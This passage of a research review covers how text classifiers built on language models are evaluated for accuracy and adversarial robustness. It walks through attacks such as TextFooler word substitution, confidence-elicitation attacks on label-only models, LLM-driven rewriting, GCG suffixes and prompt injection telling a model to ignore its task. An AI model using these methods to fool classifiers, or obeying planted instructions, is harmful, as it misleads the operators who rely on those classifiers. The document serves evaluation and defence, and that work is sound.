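n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 85% to 82% requires n = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1476) / 0.0009, or about 2,400 texts per period and 4,800 in all. A paired test with the pattern of changes above would need fewer than 800. Larger losses require far fewer texts, and about 250 per period are enough to detect a fall from 85% to 75%. Studies with a few hundred texts per year can therefore detect a large drop but will usually miss a gradual decline, so a non-significant result from such a study is weak evidence that a model has kept its accuracy.

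Making many comparisons raises the risk of false alarms. If a shop tests its classifier every month against the same starting score, at the 5% significance level, it has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent. Chandrahas corrected for this when comparing the scores of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, all between 0.8 and 1.3 points, were not significant.

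A model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, which adds noise to its score. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise but not the error that comes from the choice of texts. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging lowers the standard error of a paired comparison on a 164-question test from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

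None of these intervals include the error that comes from the wording of the instruction. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied systems in which a language model does the labelling or grading. In two applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of prompt and model were 53% to 70% too small. Collecting more texts narrows the reported interval but does not reduce this error. Using the same instruction in both periods probably removes part of it from the measured drop, but the drop might still have been different with another instruction.

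## How are adversarial test texts made, and do they keep their meaning?

An adversarial test is meaningful only if the original labels are still correct for the altered texts. Programs, people and other language models can all alter texts, but many of their attempts change the correct label.

### Changes to characters, words and sentences

*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) sorts alterations by the size of the unit of text that changes. The table shows its main types applied to the review "Stopped working after a week".

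| Level | Alteration | Altered review |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Typing error | Stopped wroking after a week |
| Character | Look-alike symbol | St0pped working after a week |
| Word | Synonym | Quit working after a week |
| Word | Another word that fits the context | Stopped working after a month |
| Word | Different grammatical form | Stops working after a week |
| Sentence | New structure | After a week, it no longer worked |
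| Sentence | Irrelevant addition | Stopped working after a week. True is not false. |

Small edits can matter because a language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A misspelling can split a familiar word into pieces that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. Chen and colleagues also note that ordinary customers make typing errors and choose different synonyms, while irrelevant additions mostly come from people trying to mislead a classifier. A shop therefore needs different tests for careless typing and for fake reviews.

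### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler, the word-replacing program from *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs the model's score for each label, such as a probability, but doesn't need access to the model's parameters. In an invented example, a classifier with two classes, positive and negative, gives the review "Disappointing phone with a weak battery" a 0.95 probability of being negative.

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. Deleting "disappointing" lowers it to 0.70 and deleting "weak" lowers it to 0.82, while the other words make almost no difference. If a deletion flips the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves that word up the ranking. It then discards function words such as "with" and "a".
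2. **Find near-synonyms.** For the top word, the program takes up to 50 of the closest words in a set of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings near each other. The cosine similarity, a measure of closeness with a maximum of 1, must be above 0.7. "Disappointing" might yield "unsatisfying", "frustrating", "saddening" and "disappointment".
3. **Filter them.** The program removes words with a different part of speech, here "disappointment". It also removes words that change the sentence too much according to a separate model that compares whole sentences. Suppose this eliminates "saddening".
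4. **Substitute and query.** The classifier scores each remaining version. "Frustrating" gives 0.91 and "unsatisfying" gives 0.68, so neither flips the label. The program keeps "unsatisfying", which lowered the score more, and moves on to "weak". Replacing that with "frail" brings the score down to 0.44, and the label becomes positive.

The result is "Unsatisfying phone with a frail battery", which is still a negative review. If several candidates had flipped the label, the program would have chosen the one closest to the original sentence.

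Fooling a fine-tuned BERT took an average of 166 queries per review for film reviews of about 20 words. The attack depends heavily on the ranking step. BERT labelled 11.5% of the reviews correctly after the attack, but 68.3% when the program chose the same share of words at random instead of by rank.

The filters let some bad substitutions through. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", because "testify" is close to a different sense of "show".

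Several related attacks, including BERT-Attack, use a language model to predict which words could fill a given position. The replacements fit the context but can reverse its meaning, because "hate" fits almost anywhere that "love" does. Chen and colleagues show a positive review in which BERT-Attack changed "I love the way" to "I hate the way". The classifier switched its label to negative, which counted as a successful attack even though negative was now correct.

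### When the model returns only a label

If the shop uses a zero-shot model through a vendor's service, the model may return only the word "negative", without a probability. Deleting "weak" would usually leave that answer unchanged, so TextFooler could not rank the words.

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes earlier attacks that replace many words at once until the label changes, then gradually bring the text closer to the original while checking that the label stays wrong. Every check uses a query, which is a problem when the vendor limits requests.

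Formento and colleagues get a substitute for the missing score by asking the model how confident it is. One prompt asks for several guesses at the label (20 on two of the three datasets), and a second asks for a confidence level for each guess, from "lowest" to "highest". The program converts each level into one to five points and totals the points for each label. Apart from small constants, a label's share of the points serves as its probability. The program then tries near-synonyms for up to five words and keeps any replacement that lowers the correct label's share. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Formento and colleagues report more successful attacks with fewer queries than the best earlier method for models that return only a label.

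The target in these experiments differs somewhat from the classifier a shop would use. The model's final label also comes from its combined guesses, so a review that flips that label might not flip the answer to a plain request for one label. A customer who can only submit reviews cannot make the shop's system state its confidence, although the shop's own testers can.

### Rewriting by another model

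Language models can also rewrite the whole text. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) built an attack called Dynamic Deceptor, which uses language models in several roles. If the target correctly labels a message as spam, one model generates an explanation for the label and a second turns the explanation into instructions. A third rewrites the message, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. The process repeats for up to eight rounds if the target still labels the message as spam or the similarity is too low. Static Deceptor, a version that is cheaper to run, uses a single rewriting model with fixed instructions and feedback after each round on whether the rewrite succeeded.

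An older attack, PromptAttack, has a language model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase the text without such guidance. It fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in fewer than 2% of attempts, while the two new attacks succeeded in 25% to 100%, depending on the task and model. If a modern model resists unguided edits, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who adapts.

The new success rates are probably too high in places, because a language model also did the similarity check. When Llama-3-70B played all the roles, Static Deceptor beat the more elaborate version on both spam datasets. Sultana and colleagues found that many of its outputs were short fragments of the original message, which Llama had still scored as highly similar. A fragment that no longer advertises anything is arguably not spam. For hate speech, even an accurate similarity score would not show whether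 the correct label had stayed the same, since removing one insult can change the label and leave most of the meaning in place.

### Searching against the model or reusing a fixed set

All the attacks above search for errors in a particular model, so each model is tested on different texts. A fixed set gives every model the same texts and avoids a new search for each one, but its makers have to choose some older models to attack when they build it.

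Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built AdvGLUE by altering texts from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. They ran attacks including TextFooler and BERT-Attack on BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models. They kept an altered text only if it fooled all three, and dropped word-level alterations that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the set if at least four chose the original label.

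AdvGLUE also includes items that people wrote by hand or from templates. One is "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying", which tests whether a model can tell a current opinion from an earlier one. These items make up 747 of the 4,978 in the test set. They weren't made by altering GLUE texts, so a tester can't pair them with originals.

Some adversarial test texts come from ANLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one passage supports, contradicts or leaves open a second statement. Human writers composed examples to fool the current model, developers trained a stronger model on those examples, and the writers then tried to fool that one. *DecodingTrust* (2023) introduced AdvGLUE++, a set of texts generated to fool three later open models, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, and used it to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

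A fixed set of adversarial texts can understate a new model's weakness because it contains texts that fooled other models. *Is BERT Really Robust?* took altered film reviews that had fooled one model and tested them on two others, which still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly. Searching for alterations that fooled those two models directly would have found many more errors. Newer models may also have seen the public part of AdvGLUE during training.

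AdvGLUE can also overstate a model's weakness because it leaves out texts that resisted attack. On its sentiment task, the attacks fooled their target models in 63.5% of attempts on average, but only 6.5% of attempts produced a text that passed every filter. A model's accuracy on this selected set does not estimate its robust accuracy on ordinary reviews. Some of the remaining texts are also ambiguous. A randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority on only 87% of the sentiment items, so a model that scores 87% may be doing about as well as a single annotator.

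### Altering the text or the instruction

*Robustness Over Time* (2023) divides a query to a language model into a description of the task, the question itself and any worked examples, and allows for adversarial content in each part. AdvGLUE alters the text to be classified, while PromptRobust alters the instruction. For example, a model tested with PromptRobust might receive "Labell this reviw positive, neutral or negative" followed by an unchanged review.

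The two tests address different risks. Customers and spammers control the text, while the shop writes the instruction and can proofread it. An altered instruction also affects every review, so a test with ten altered instructions and 1,000 reviews samples only ten alterations. A drop in accuracy on PromptRobust is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would handle misspelled reviews.

Prompt injection falls between the two, because the attacker places a new instruction inside the text, such as a request to ignore the task and answer "positive". In experiments by Sultana and colleagues, one such attack succeeded in at most 6% of attempts against GPT-4o, but in 38% to 100% against Llama-3-70B. Prompt injection tests whether a model can separate the shop's instruction from the customer's words, which is a different skill from recognising a reworded complaint.

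### Do people still give the altered text its original label?

An altered text is valid for testing a classifier if people still give it the original label. In the largest check described here, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*) showed 378 people film and service reviews that nine word-replacement attacks had altered to fool a fine-tuned classifier. The participants gave 71.9% of these reviews the original label.

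People disagreed with the official label on 11.2% of unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 of the 28.1 points of disagreement on altered reviews. The attacks also differed widely. People gave TextFooler's texts the original label 85.9% of the time, not significantly less often than unaltered reviews. The figure was 55.4% for both BAE and CLARE, which choose replacements with a language model as BERT-Attack does. That is close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

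Other checks give very different figures, even for the same attack. In *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024), people judged that 69% of the film reviews altered by TextFooler kept their label. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry to a competition in generating adversarial texts, reports a manual check in which only 11% of the texts kept their meaning, although an automatic similarity measure had given much higher scores.

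| Check | Texts | What people judged | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is BERT Really Robust?* | TextFooler, film reviews | Label | 92% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | TextFooler, film and service reviews | Label | 85.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | TextFooler, film reviews | Label | 69% |
| Chen and colleagues | Typing errors | Label and meaning | 31.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Words chosen from context | Label and meaning | 25.5% |
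| Chen and colleagues | Synonyms | Label and meaning | 20.0% |
| *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* | Competition entry | Meaning | 11% |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the question people were asked. "Stopped working after a month" and "Stopped working after a week" differ in meaning, but both are negative reviews, so checks of meaning are too strict for a sentiment test. The three label checks of TextFooler also differed in their target models, judges and similarity thresholds. The most favourable one came from TextFooler's developers, who used 100 film reviews and two judges.

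Wang and colleagues report an even higher rejection rate. Their summary says that around 90% of generated texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but this figure includes the 60–80% that automatic filters had already removed. Those texts either did not fool all three models or changed too many words. Annotators then rejected roughly 50–70% of the texts they saw, 30–40% because the annotators did not agree and another 20–30% because the label had changed.

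Invalid texts inflate the attack success rate, and a simple correction gives a rough idea of how much:

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successful texts that keep their label

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, TextFooler fooled BERT on 72.4% of film reviews, which the correction reduces to 50% (0.724 × 0.69). On news articles, CLARE had a higher success rate than Xu and colleagues' own attack, 84.4% against 82.7%, but a slightly lower one after the correction, 69% against 72%. The corrected figure can underestimate the worst case, because a program that stopped at an invalid text might have found a valid one if it had continued.

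Automatic checks are cheaper than human judges but less reliable. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, whereas people reported new errors in 40.6%. Chen and colleagues found that scores for grammar, sentence similarity and fluency did not consistently separate valid texts from invalid ones. The amount of alteration separated them better, so they give more weight to results from lightly altered texts. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of replaced words and whether people chose the right label. The two findings are compatible if heavy alteration damages the meaning of a review more often than its sentiment.

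People do not seem to be much better than programs at writing valid adversarial texts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants who were explicitly told to keep the text valid produced work of about the same quality as the algorithms', though they needed only a handful of queries where the algorithms might need thousands. The similar quality suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the task itself, which is to change a few words so that a classifier errs and readers notice nothing.

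### How much can one word do?

Changing a single word is one way to limit the damage to a text. Xu and colleagues, a team led from MIT, noticed that existing attacks often did this without aiming to. A news account of the work, Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, quotes a member of the team as saying that "most of the time" the successful texts differed by one word. The paper gives a wider range:

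| Attack on BERT | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.0% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 35.8% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 38.6% | 66.2% |

The figures are the share of each attack's successes that changed only one word. One-word changes made up most of the successes for two attacks on film reviews, but a minority for every attack on news articles.

The team then measured the power of each word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000. They put the word in every position of every correctly classified text and counted the texts whose label it could flip:

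flip capability of a word = texts it can flip / correctly classified texts

robustness to single words = 1 − average flip capability over the vocabulary

Robustness was 90.9% for news and 83.8% for film reviews, so an average word could flip the classification of 9.1% of the news articles and 16.2% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30 in all, could flip as many as 38.7% of the articles and 49.4% of the reviews. For example, the word "online" repeatedly changed the classification of news articles from business to technology.

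Chandler reports that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. This appears to refer to the 49.4% figure, which is the share of reviews that such words can flip, not the share of all reversals. The figure also counts flips where the new sentence isn't fluent or has a different meaning, such as when "terrible" replaces "wonderful". It is best read as a measure of how sensitive the classifier is to individual words.

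The team's attack based on this finding does check similarity and fluency. It tries the 50 most powerful words in different positions and picks the best result. People judged that 93% of its altered film reviews kept their label. The main experiments used BERT and a smaller relative, both fine-tuned, so a large zero-shot model may react to different words or to fewer of them.

### The same name for different edits

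Another approach applies one defined edit to every text, without searching for errors. *perturber* provides 68 such edits, from doubled spaces to paraphrases, and reports how often they preserve meaning, as judged by a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 313 pairs of original and altered texts. By its judgments, changes to layout, conventions such as quotation marks, and padding around the text always preserved meaning, while word-level edits did so 74% of the time. On average, edits intended to preserve meaning did so 67% of the time, compared with 15% for edits meant to change the content.

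These rates are preliminary because the pairs came from only six input texts. The judge may also have the weakness being tested. It gave low scores to character changes that a human reader would barely notice, such as look-alike letters, so some of those scores may reflect its own trouble with unusual characters.

The library's main purpose is to make results comparable. Research teams usually write their own versions of each edit, so "typos" may not mean the same thing in two studies. For example, the typing errors in AdvGLUE include look-alike symbols and spaces inside short words, while Chen and colleagues count look-alikes separately and include repeated letters. TextFooler originally set the similarity threshold for synonyms at 0.7, but Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.8 for sentiment.

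How a study combines its results can matter even more. Chen and colleagues generated at least 100 misspelled versions of each film review and gave them to a fine-tuned RoBERTa that scored 95.3% on the originals. At the lightest level of alteration, the model labelled 90.1% of the versions correctly on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the reviews.

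## How much accuracy do language models lose to adversarial inputs?

Language models can lose anywhere from almost none to almost all of their accuracy, depending mainly on how hard someone searches for inputs the model misclassifies. Typing errors, new layouts and reworded sentences that were not designed to fool a particular model typically lower its score by between a few percent and a quarter. A program that searches for text to fool a specific model can bring its accuracy close to zero.

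Training a classifier on attacked texts is the best-supported way to reduce the loss. A larger model helps on only some tasks. Longer reasoning before the answer helps against some attacks, but most of the evidence comes from tasks other than text classification.

### Larger classifiers under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how the robustness of classifiers changes with their size. They fine-tuned two families of open models on 20,000 labelled examples per task. The Pythia models, a research family, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the newer, stronger Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models learned all six tasks in the table, and the Qwen2.5 models the first four.

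| Task | What the classifier decides | Minimum clean accuracy, smallest Pythia | Minimum clean accuracy, largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot replies is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot replies is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |
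| PasswordMatch | Whether two strings are identical | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Whether the first word is longer than the second | 87.6% | 96.0% |

All three attack programs add a short string of tokens to the text. One tries strings at random, while the others search for strings that push the model towards the wrong label. The strongest, GCG, needs access to the model's parameters, which an outsider attacking a private classifier would not normally have. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, the added string cannot change the correct label. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample by hand to see whether the string had changed it.

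The attack success rate here counts only texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack. On Helpful and Harmless, it is still hard to separate vulnerability to attack from low ability, because even the largest Pythia classifier's accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

On IMDB, larger Pythia models were much more robust. The GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Robust accuracy was therefore close to zero for the smallest model and at least 76% for the largest (0.955 × 0.80).

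Larger models did not have that advantage on every task. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models seemed no more robust than smaller ones. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and not clearly on Helpful. Testing on unaltered emails would not have revealed the weakness on Spam, because both the smallest and the largest models label at least 98% of them correctly.

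Howe and colleagues used a stronger attack on some tasks than on others to keep these success rates away from 0% and 100%. The rates can therefore be used to compare models only on the same task, not to judge which task is hardest to defend.

Robustness rose more consistently with size in a seventh test, which measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests, as each larger model was more robust than the one before. Howe and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received and the classifiers had not. Larger models appear to learn more from each example of an attack.

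### Training on attacked texts

In each round of adversarial training, the developer attacks the current classifier, adds the attacked texts and their correct labels to a pool, and trains the classifier on a mixture of texts from the pool and ordinary ones. Howe and colleagues added 200 attacked texts to the pool in each round and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts in total. Because each round attacks the latest version of the classifier, the new texts target the weaknesses that remain.

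Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing power that they used more in total.

Adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss defined earlier instead of the ordinary average loss. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the developer has to know the set of permitted changes, A(x), in advance, but a real attacker can make changes outside that set.

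Howe and colleagues tested how much this matters by training against one attack and testing with another:

- **A weaker program.** Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker search program, whatever their size.
- **A stronger program.** Training against random strings gave limited protection from GCG. The success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.
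- **A slightly different position.** The training attacks put the string at the end of the text. When the string came 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
- **A very different position.** When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although this test used only one training run.

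A spam filter trained to resist text added at the end of a message may not withstand text added at the start. Larger models do seem to generalise better from the attacks they were trained on, and size improves this generalisation more consistently than it improves robustness before such training.

### Attackers and defenders with larger budgets

Giving the attack more compute smoothly raised its success rate against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Accuracy under attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much compute the attack used. On Spam, for example, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, an attack with the same compute succeeded less than 10% of the time.

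Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker must spend to maintain a 2% success rate on Spam as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the relationship was roughly a straight line, which corresponds to:

attack compute needed = k × (adversarial training compute)^s

The exponent s was below 1 for every model size, so the compute an attacker needs to keep the same success rate grows more slowly than the defender's training compute. If s were 0.5, a defender who doubled training compute would force the attacker to use only 1.41 times as much as before. When both sides double their compute, the attack success rate rises.

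The constant k is more encouraging for defenders because it was higher for larger models. If that continues, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model would take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from models of up to about 12 billion parameters and one kind of defence. The comparison also leaves out a practical advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, whereas an attacker using GCG has to run a new search for each text.

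### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether this extra computation makes o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. In one experiment, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, or the correct answer plus one. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate approached zero in many settings, although the models had no adversarial training for these tasks.

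Human attackers also found it harder to mislead models that reasoned for longer. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. When the team reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, but the success rates at the top three levels were almost the same.

Extra reasoning did not help when the rule was ambiguous. Attackers could reword some harmful requests until it was unclear whether answering them broke a policy, and they kept finding such wordings at every level of reasoning. If the same applies to classification, longer reasoning should help more with labels that follow from a clear definition than with labels that depend on unstated conventions, as many hate speech labels do.

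None of these experiments tested text classification. The closest was a test of image classification, in which more reasoning generally raised accuracy on adversarially altered images. It also raised accuracy on the unaltered versions, so part of the gain probably came from better image recognition.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the instructions planted in its input to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, as in the OpenAI study.

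The result reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. For a model called R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction's effects fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being harmful, then over L tokens:

probability of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

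With p = 0.0001, the bound is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This is a serious problem if the reasoning contains a password that an attacker can read. It matters less for a classifier that returns only a label, because the wrong label can appear in the model's reasoning even when the final label is right.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that the results are mixed because extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. It finds larger gains in models that are already robust. If this is right, longer reasoning works best when combined with adversarial training and is a poor substitute for that training.

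Evidence conflicts on whether step-by-step reasoning makes models more robust to typing errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on unaltered maths word problems from 42% to 90%, but that accuracy with reasoning fell to 70% when letters were swapped. On three other benchmarks, step-by-step reasoning had no consistent advantage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Lam and colleagues in which prompting models to reason step by step made them significantly more robust. The type of alteration may explain part of the difference, because a model can reason about whether to obey a planted instruction but may not notice that it has misread a misspelled word. The GPT-4o experiment also used only 100 items per benchmark, so it could have missed modest benefits.

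### Changes that nobody optimised

A classifier can have both a small average loss of accuracy and a very high attack success rate. Suppose a random alteration has a 2% chance of making a classifier mislabel a review it would otherwise get right. If every such review is altered once, the classifier loses about 2% of its correct answers. An attacker who can try 100 alterations of each review, each with an independent 2% chance, succeeds on about 87% of the reviews (1 − 0.98^100). In practice the chances are not independent, since some reviews are still labeled correctly after most alterations, but the gap between the two measures can still be very large.

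*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) measured the average-case accuracy loss for 23 models, using alterations that were not designed to fool any of them. A language model rewrote each test item in two ways, one replacing words with synonyms and the other changing the sentence structure, for example from active to passive.

| Benchmark | Task | Average loss from new words | Average loss from new structure |
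|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 7.72 points of accuracy | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage | 3.38 points of F1 | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA | Free-form answers to clinical questions | 1.25 points out of 50 | 0.54 points out of 50 |

MMLU is the closest of these to classification because the model picks one of four options. But the options differ from question to question, and the rewriting changed them too. In one example, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory by the psychologist Abraham Maslow, became "Ladder of necessities". A model may get the new version wrong only because the name is unfamiliar. On SQuAD, where the rewriting had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, new words lowered the score by less than half as many points as on MMLU. The SQuAD result is arguably a better guide for a shop that classifies reviews,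 because its labels stay the same however customers word their reviews.

The word changes barely affected the models' ranking on MMLU but affected it more on the other two benchmarks. GPT-4.1-Nano, for example, fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD.

Changes that don't replace any words can reduce accuracy more. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, tested three open models on classification tasks, with 200 random alterations of each example. Some alterations changed the prompt's layout, and others added typing errors, look-alike characters or markup. The table shows the average relative drop in balanced accuracy, another name for macro recall.

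| Model | Layout changes | Typing errors and similar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 21.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 2.8% |

These averages overstate the usual loss. Zhou and colleagues were studying how to repair the loss, so they kept only tasks on which a model had scored at least 70% on the originals and then lost more than 1%. The figures therefore show how large the loss can be when it occurs, but give little information about how often it occurs. The loss varied widely even among these tasks, and the largest drop was 62.2%.

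Their repair estimates how far the alterations shift the model's score for each label and subtracts it. With layout changes, the repair recovered an average of 93% of Qwen's loss and 68% of Olmo's, but only 20% of Llama's, and it lowered balanced accuracy on unaltered texts by 3% to 5%. With typing errors, the drop on unaltered texts reached 16% for Llama, so the repair makes sense only if altered texts are common.

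Other work reports milder effects. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues in which many language models were surprisingly robust to spelling mistakes, scanning errors and synonyms. The disagreement may be partly due to the tasks Zhou and colleagues chose and the small size of their models.

### When the topic changes but the label does not

A classifier can also lose accuracy because it has learned to rely on the topic. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) studied a fine-tuned model that labels medical articles by type, such as case report or randomised controlled trial. An article's type does not depend on its topic, so they replaced diseases, drugs and other topic terms with different ones of the same kind. In one example, they replaced colorectal cancer with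 a form of bladder cancer.

The harshest test replaced every identified topic term and also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random. Micro F1 fell from 0.668 to 0.573, a drop of 9.5 points, or 14% in relative terms. A random deletion could occasionally remove a word that defines the study type, such as "randomised", so a few of the errors may be unavoidable.

They also report an attack success rate of 25.4%, although no program searched for errors. This rate is the share of correctly assigned labels that the model no longer assigned after the changes. It is much higher than the relative drop in F1, partly because precision fell by only 2.8 points and partly because the model found some correct labels that it had missed in the original articles. Recall on the original articles was 0.658, so losing 25.4% of the correct labels would have lowered it by 16.7 points. It fell by 14.5 points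 because the newly found labels added back about 2.2 points.

Training can reduce this reliance on topic. Ming and colleagues replaced the topic terms in half of the training articles with generic markers such as "disorder" or "chemical". This cut the overall drop in micro F1 from 9.5 to 6.7 points, with no loss on the original articles. For randomised controlled trials in humans, the drop shrank from 19.2 to 10.1 points. Another method, which penalises the model if its internal representation reveals the article's topic, left the overall drop at 9.5 points when used alone.

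These results fit those of Howe and colleagues, whose classifiers became robust to the attacks they were trained on and to similar ones. In both studies, training helped when the examples included the kind of change the model was later tested on.

### Why larger models can appear more fragile

Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of model size depends on the task. On MMLU, larger models lost more points when words changed, and the correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its loss was 0.84. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67.

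The MMLU correlation comes partly from small models having little accuracy to lose. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% before any change, so its loss of 0.9 points says almost nothing about robustness. A fairer comparison divides each model's loss by its advantage over guessing:

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss in points | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
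|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

By this measure, the larger Llama and Qwen models are more robust than the smaller ones, but size makes almost no difference for Gemma. The corrected figures are closer to those from RUPbench, a test of altered reasoning problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* cites RUPbench as evidence that larger models are more robust to alterations.

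The choice of measure does not explain every conflicting result. On Spam, a much larger Pythia model was easier to attack, even though the success rate already excluded texts the model got wrong before the attack. Larger models are probably modestly more robust on average, but there are enough exceptions that an organization would have to test models on its own task.

### Newer versions and newer models

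Newer models are not necessarily more robust either. *Robustness Over Time* tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen on altered classification inputs, such as a film review in which "you'd be happy to listen" was changed to "you'd be jovial to listen".

Of three GPT-3.5 versions, the one from November 2023 misclassified the most altered inputs, even though it was better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were somewhat more robust overall, but the Llama 3 models did much worse. Larger Llama and Qwen models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The altered inputs came from attacks on other models, so attacking each version directly would probably cause more errors than these tests found.

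More recent models have faced harder disguises. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-Nano could recognise that a message was asking for help with mathematics. GPT-4o had rewritten a set of maths problems at three levels:

| Disguise | GPT-5-Nano | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 93% | 98% |
| Different structure | 64% | 98% |
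| Different genre, such as a bug report | 34% | 64% |

GPT-5 handled the first two disguises almost perfectly, but it missed more than a third of the problems in the last group. Some of those misses may not be real errors, since a person might reasonably file a maths problem written as a bug report under programming. The paper also used these two models to check that the levels became harder, so a decline from one level to the next is partly built into the test. The wide gap between the models on the second level is more informative, because GPT-5 scored 98% there, which shows that the original intent was still recognisable.

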